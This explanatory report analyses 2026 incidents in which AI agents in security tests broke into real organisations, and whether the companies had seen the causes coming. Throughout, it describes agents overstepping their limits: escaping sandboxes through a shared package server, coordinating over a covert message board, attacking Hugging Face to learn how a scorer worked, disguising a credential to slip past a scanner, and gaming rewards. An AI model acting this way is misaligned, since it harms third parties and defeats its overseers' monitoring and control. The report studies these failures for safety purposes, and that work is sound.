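In the summer of 2026, tests meant to measure the danger of AI models caused real damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Both companies have published dated accounts of what they knew, so readers can check whether anyone had recorded the causes beforehand.

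### What happened

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared package server. They used this server to exchange messages and then to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's systems, partly with login credentials left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

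METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that nobody could solve. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked.

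Anthropic checked its records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of Irregular, an outside company, gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

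### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI's report includes these signs from before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who is reported to have noticed | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to get online through the package server during training, and failed | Nobody | None |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes on the server | Nobody | None |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw some of this at about the time | None |
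| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Monitoring software and on-call staff | Staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of the server | Monitoring software and responders | Rebuilt the server and closed the known holes |

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got online again through a different flaw in the server, which OpenAI had not known about.

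The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. Turner found this kind of scattered information in his accident reports.

The table relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's reviewers did not examine the earlier incidents from training, although OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which it expects could take weeks or months.

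OpenAI had also seen warning signs in another model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which staff had begun to use inside the company. Staff told it to post some results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran a test, and disguised a login credential to get past a scanner.

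OpenAI responded by pausing internal use of the model and building a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It restored access several weeks before it published the account on 20 July, and wrote that it had since seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. On the same day, its investigators found evidence that other agents might have broken into Hugging Face. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, which covered the monitored model, because the July agents were working in tests without the same protection. OpenAI had found the tendency and considered it serious enough to pause a model, but had applied the remedy to only one use.

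### Anthropic's warnings

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until July, but Anthropic already knew a good deal about models that cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. By spring, staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. In April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed tasks stayed in use.

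Also in April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It was worried about well-resourced attackers and the growing number of agents working inside the company. In this effort, Anthropic overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. For those, it mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

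Whether Anthropic knew the causes beforehand depends on which causes one accepts, and the company changed its mind about them. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had acted on a false statement about internet access. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Nobody had recorded the misconfiguration beforehand, but Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login credentials.

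Some of these descriptions came too late to be warnings. Mythos Preview was still in training in February, a month after the Opus 4.6 incident. All four incidents also happened in tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, so some of the system cards presumably appeared after the incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February and "low" in August. Break-ins at a few organisations don't prove either rating wrong, because both concerned catastrophes.

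| Condition | On record before the incident? | How seriously the company took it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents could get out through the package server | Yes, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Let the test continue in June; repaired the server in July and resumed within two days |
| OpenAI: models pursue a score by unintended means | Yes, in about ten years of research and in the long-running model's behaviour | Paused that model's internal use |
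| OpenAI: weak monitoring of research tests | No warning reported | Concentrated on monitoring coding work |
| Anthropic: test machines open to the internet | No | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: models cheat or act recklessly | Yes, in milder forms, in training from February and in some system cards | Discarded some training and froze its training tasks |
| Anthropic: weak monitoring of outside tests | No warning reported | Overlooked it in the April security effort |

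### What outsiders had predicted

Researchers elsewhere had also recorded models cheating. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* is an automated summary of a report that METR published in May. According to the summary, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and about 25 of the 44 misbehaviour incidents that METR analysed involved deception. These figures make it unsurprising that an agent with an impossible task would look for a way to cheat, but they don't indicate that it would break into another company to do so.

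Rohin Shah, an outside researcher who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made a relevant forecast in an 80,000 Hours interview published on 2 June. He said the natural prediction was that models would learn to "grab short-term reward" and not develop ambitious long-term goals. Less than six weeks later, hundreds of agents attacked a company for clues about a test score. This fits his prediction fairly well, although some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But Shah was explaining why he worried less about training that accidentally makes AI deceptive, and his forecast roughly predicted the agents' goal but not how much harm they would do to reach it.

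### Did anything single these conditions out?

The companies had other problems to worry about, some of which nobody has publicly linked to an outside incident. OpenAI's long-running model tried to get into other employees' computers and issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained models on their private reasoning, which might teach the models to hide it. The Next Web reports that filters against help with biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors during the eleven months ending in April 2026. Someone who knew all this in June could reasonably have ranked the missing filters first, since a biological attack would be far worse than a stolen dataset.

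The package server stood out in one way, because the agents' behaviour there kept getting worse. They failed to get online on 8 May, succeeded on 26 May and took administrator control on 26 June. The individual alerts are harder to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar ones led to nothing. There were probably many, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe computers.

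The evidence about impossible tasks is better because it includes a comparison. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI worked out these percentages after the attack, but it could have kept a list of unsolved tasks beforehand. Similarly, in Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to real organisations after they had trouble reaching their intended targets, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when its target became unavailable.

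Anthropic's review in April showed that broken tasks are also common. Most presumably never lead to a break-in, so they would be a poor basis for forecasting one. But removing a task that nobody can solve takes little effort, so the repair rule would justify doing it even if the chance of harm were small.

### Found but not ranked, or visible only afterwards?

One reading, which fits OpenAI well, is that the companies had found the danger but gave it too little weight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

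The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the best evidence for this reading. OpenAI had repaired what Reason calls tokens, the particular holes in the server, but not the type, a shared service that gave highly persistent agents a possible way out. Even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, people could have suspected that agents that had just taken over a server might do it again. In the responders' defence, they had closed the routes they knew about, and the first three attempts to get out after the rebuild failed.

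The other reading, that the danger became visible only afterwards, draws its best support from how the attack developed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up their message board. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. To predict the attack, an analyst would have had to anticipate this mistaken belief as well as the broken tasks and the cooperation among hundreds of agents.

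Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack had surprised her. Hindsight bias usually makes known outcomes seem less surprising, so her reaction is some evidence that experts had not expected it. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of such severe misbehaviour. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

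Nobody knew about the open connection at Irregular, but a tester could have found it beforehand by checking whether the machine could load a web page. The break-ins were not hard to find either. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day, although its search missed the fourth. The evidence had been in its transcripts for months. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had mainly lacked a reason to look until OpenAI's disclosure.

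Most of the conditions were known or easy to check, but the particular route to Hugging Face was probably visible only afterwards. This resembles Reason's distinction between latent conditions and local triggers. Both companies had acted on related dangers elsewhere but left their tests less protected. One reason, Anthropic suggests, is that a test can look safe when all its targets are fictional.

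### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to all work that involves tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. If this rule had applied on 27 June and staff had treated the alert as serious, they would have had to stop the test.

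The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. But it had improved its methods for detecting this behaviour after learning what the agents did, so the claim has the same weakness as its earlier claim that an audit would have revealed calculator hacking.

Anthropic asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task has a solution, and tell the model what it may not do. It also built monitors that can block an escape attempt as it happens, and these reliably caught the behaviour when run on the old transcripts. As at Waterfall, though, a weakness in one defence had created a weakness in another. A separate set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment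 as simulated.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training could produce such attacks. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that models had gamed or that reviewers had judged open to gaming. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models, including the original Opus 4.8, never did. Accident investigators can rarely test a suspected cause by introducing it and seeing whether the accident follows. The result makes flawed training a plausible cause of the July attack but doesn't prove it, because ordinary training contains a smaller share of flawed tasks.

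Another simulation copied the conditions of Anthropic's own incidents:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (attacked a real company) | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 (not involved in the incidents) | 39% |
| Mythos 5 (published the malicious package) | 82% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but the ranking would not have shown that Opus 4.7 was more dangerous than Opus 4.8. A model also needed an open connection to cause a real incident. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

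### Did later incidents have the same causes?

OpenAI had not yet traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents when, on 19 July, agents in similar tests took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, again through the package server. The causes were much the same, but OpenAI had not yet made its main changes. Anthropic's fourth incident also involved a misconfigured environment from the same partner, but it happened before the other three and was just discovered later.

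In an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, by contrast, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. Better isolation would not have been the remedy, because the test required a connection. The incident suggests that the model's recklessness could cause harm even when testers make no mistake about isolation.

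By the end of November, people were using the phrase "escaped AI" for cases with little in common. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, separated the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's misconfigured tests from a case involving the coding tool Cursor and from a controlled experiment by Anthropic. In the first three, he located the weak point in ordinary computer infrastructure. His analysis is useful for counting repeats, though a model's tendency to exploit a weak point can also be a cause. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in tests. This suggests that the tendency remained after the summer's repairs.

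Showing that the repairs worked would take many more tests. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. By the 3 ÷ N rule, Anthropic would need about 141,000 more comparable runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. It runs enough tests to reach that number, but by then it would probably be testing different models.
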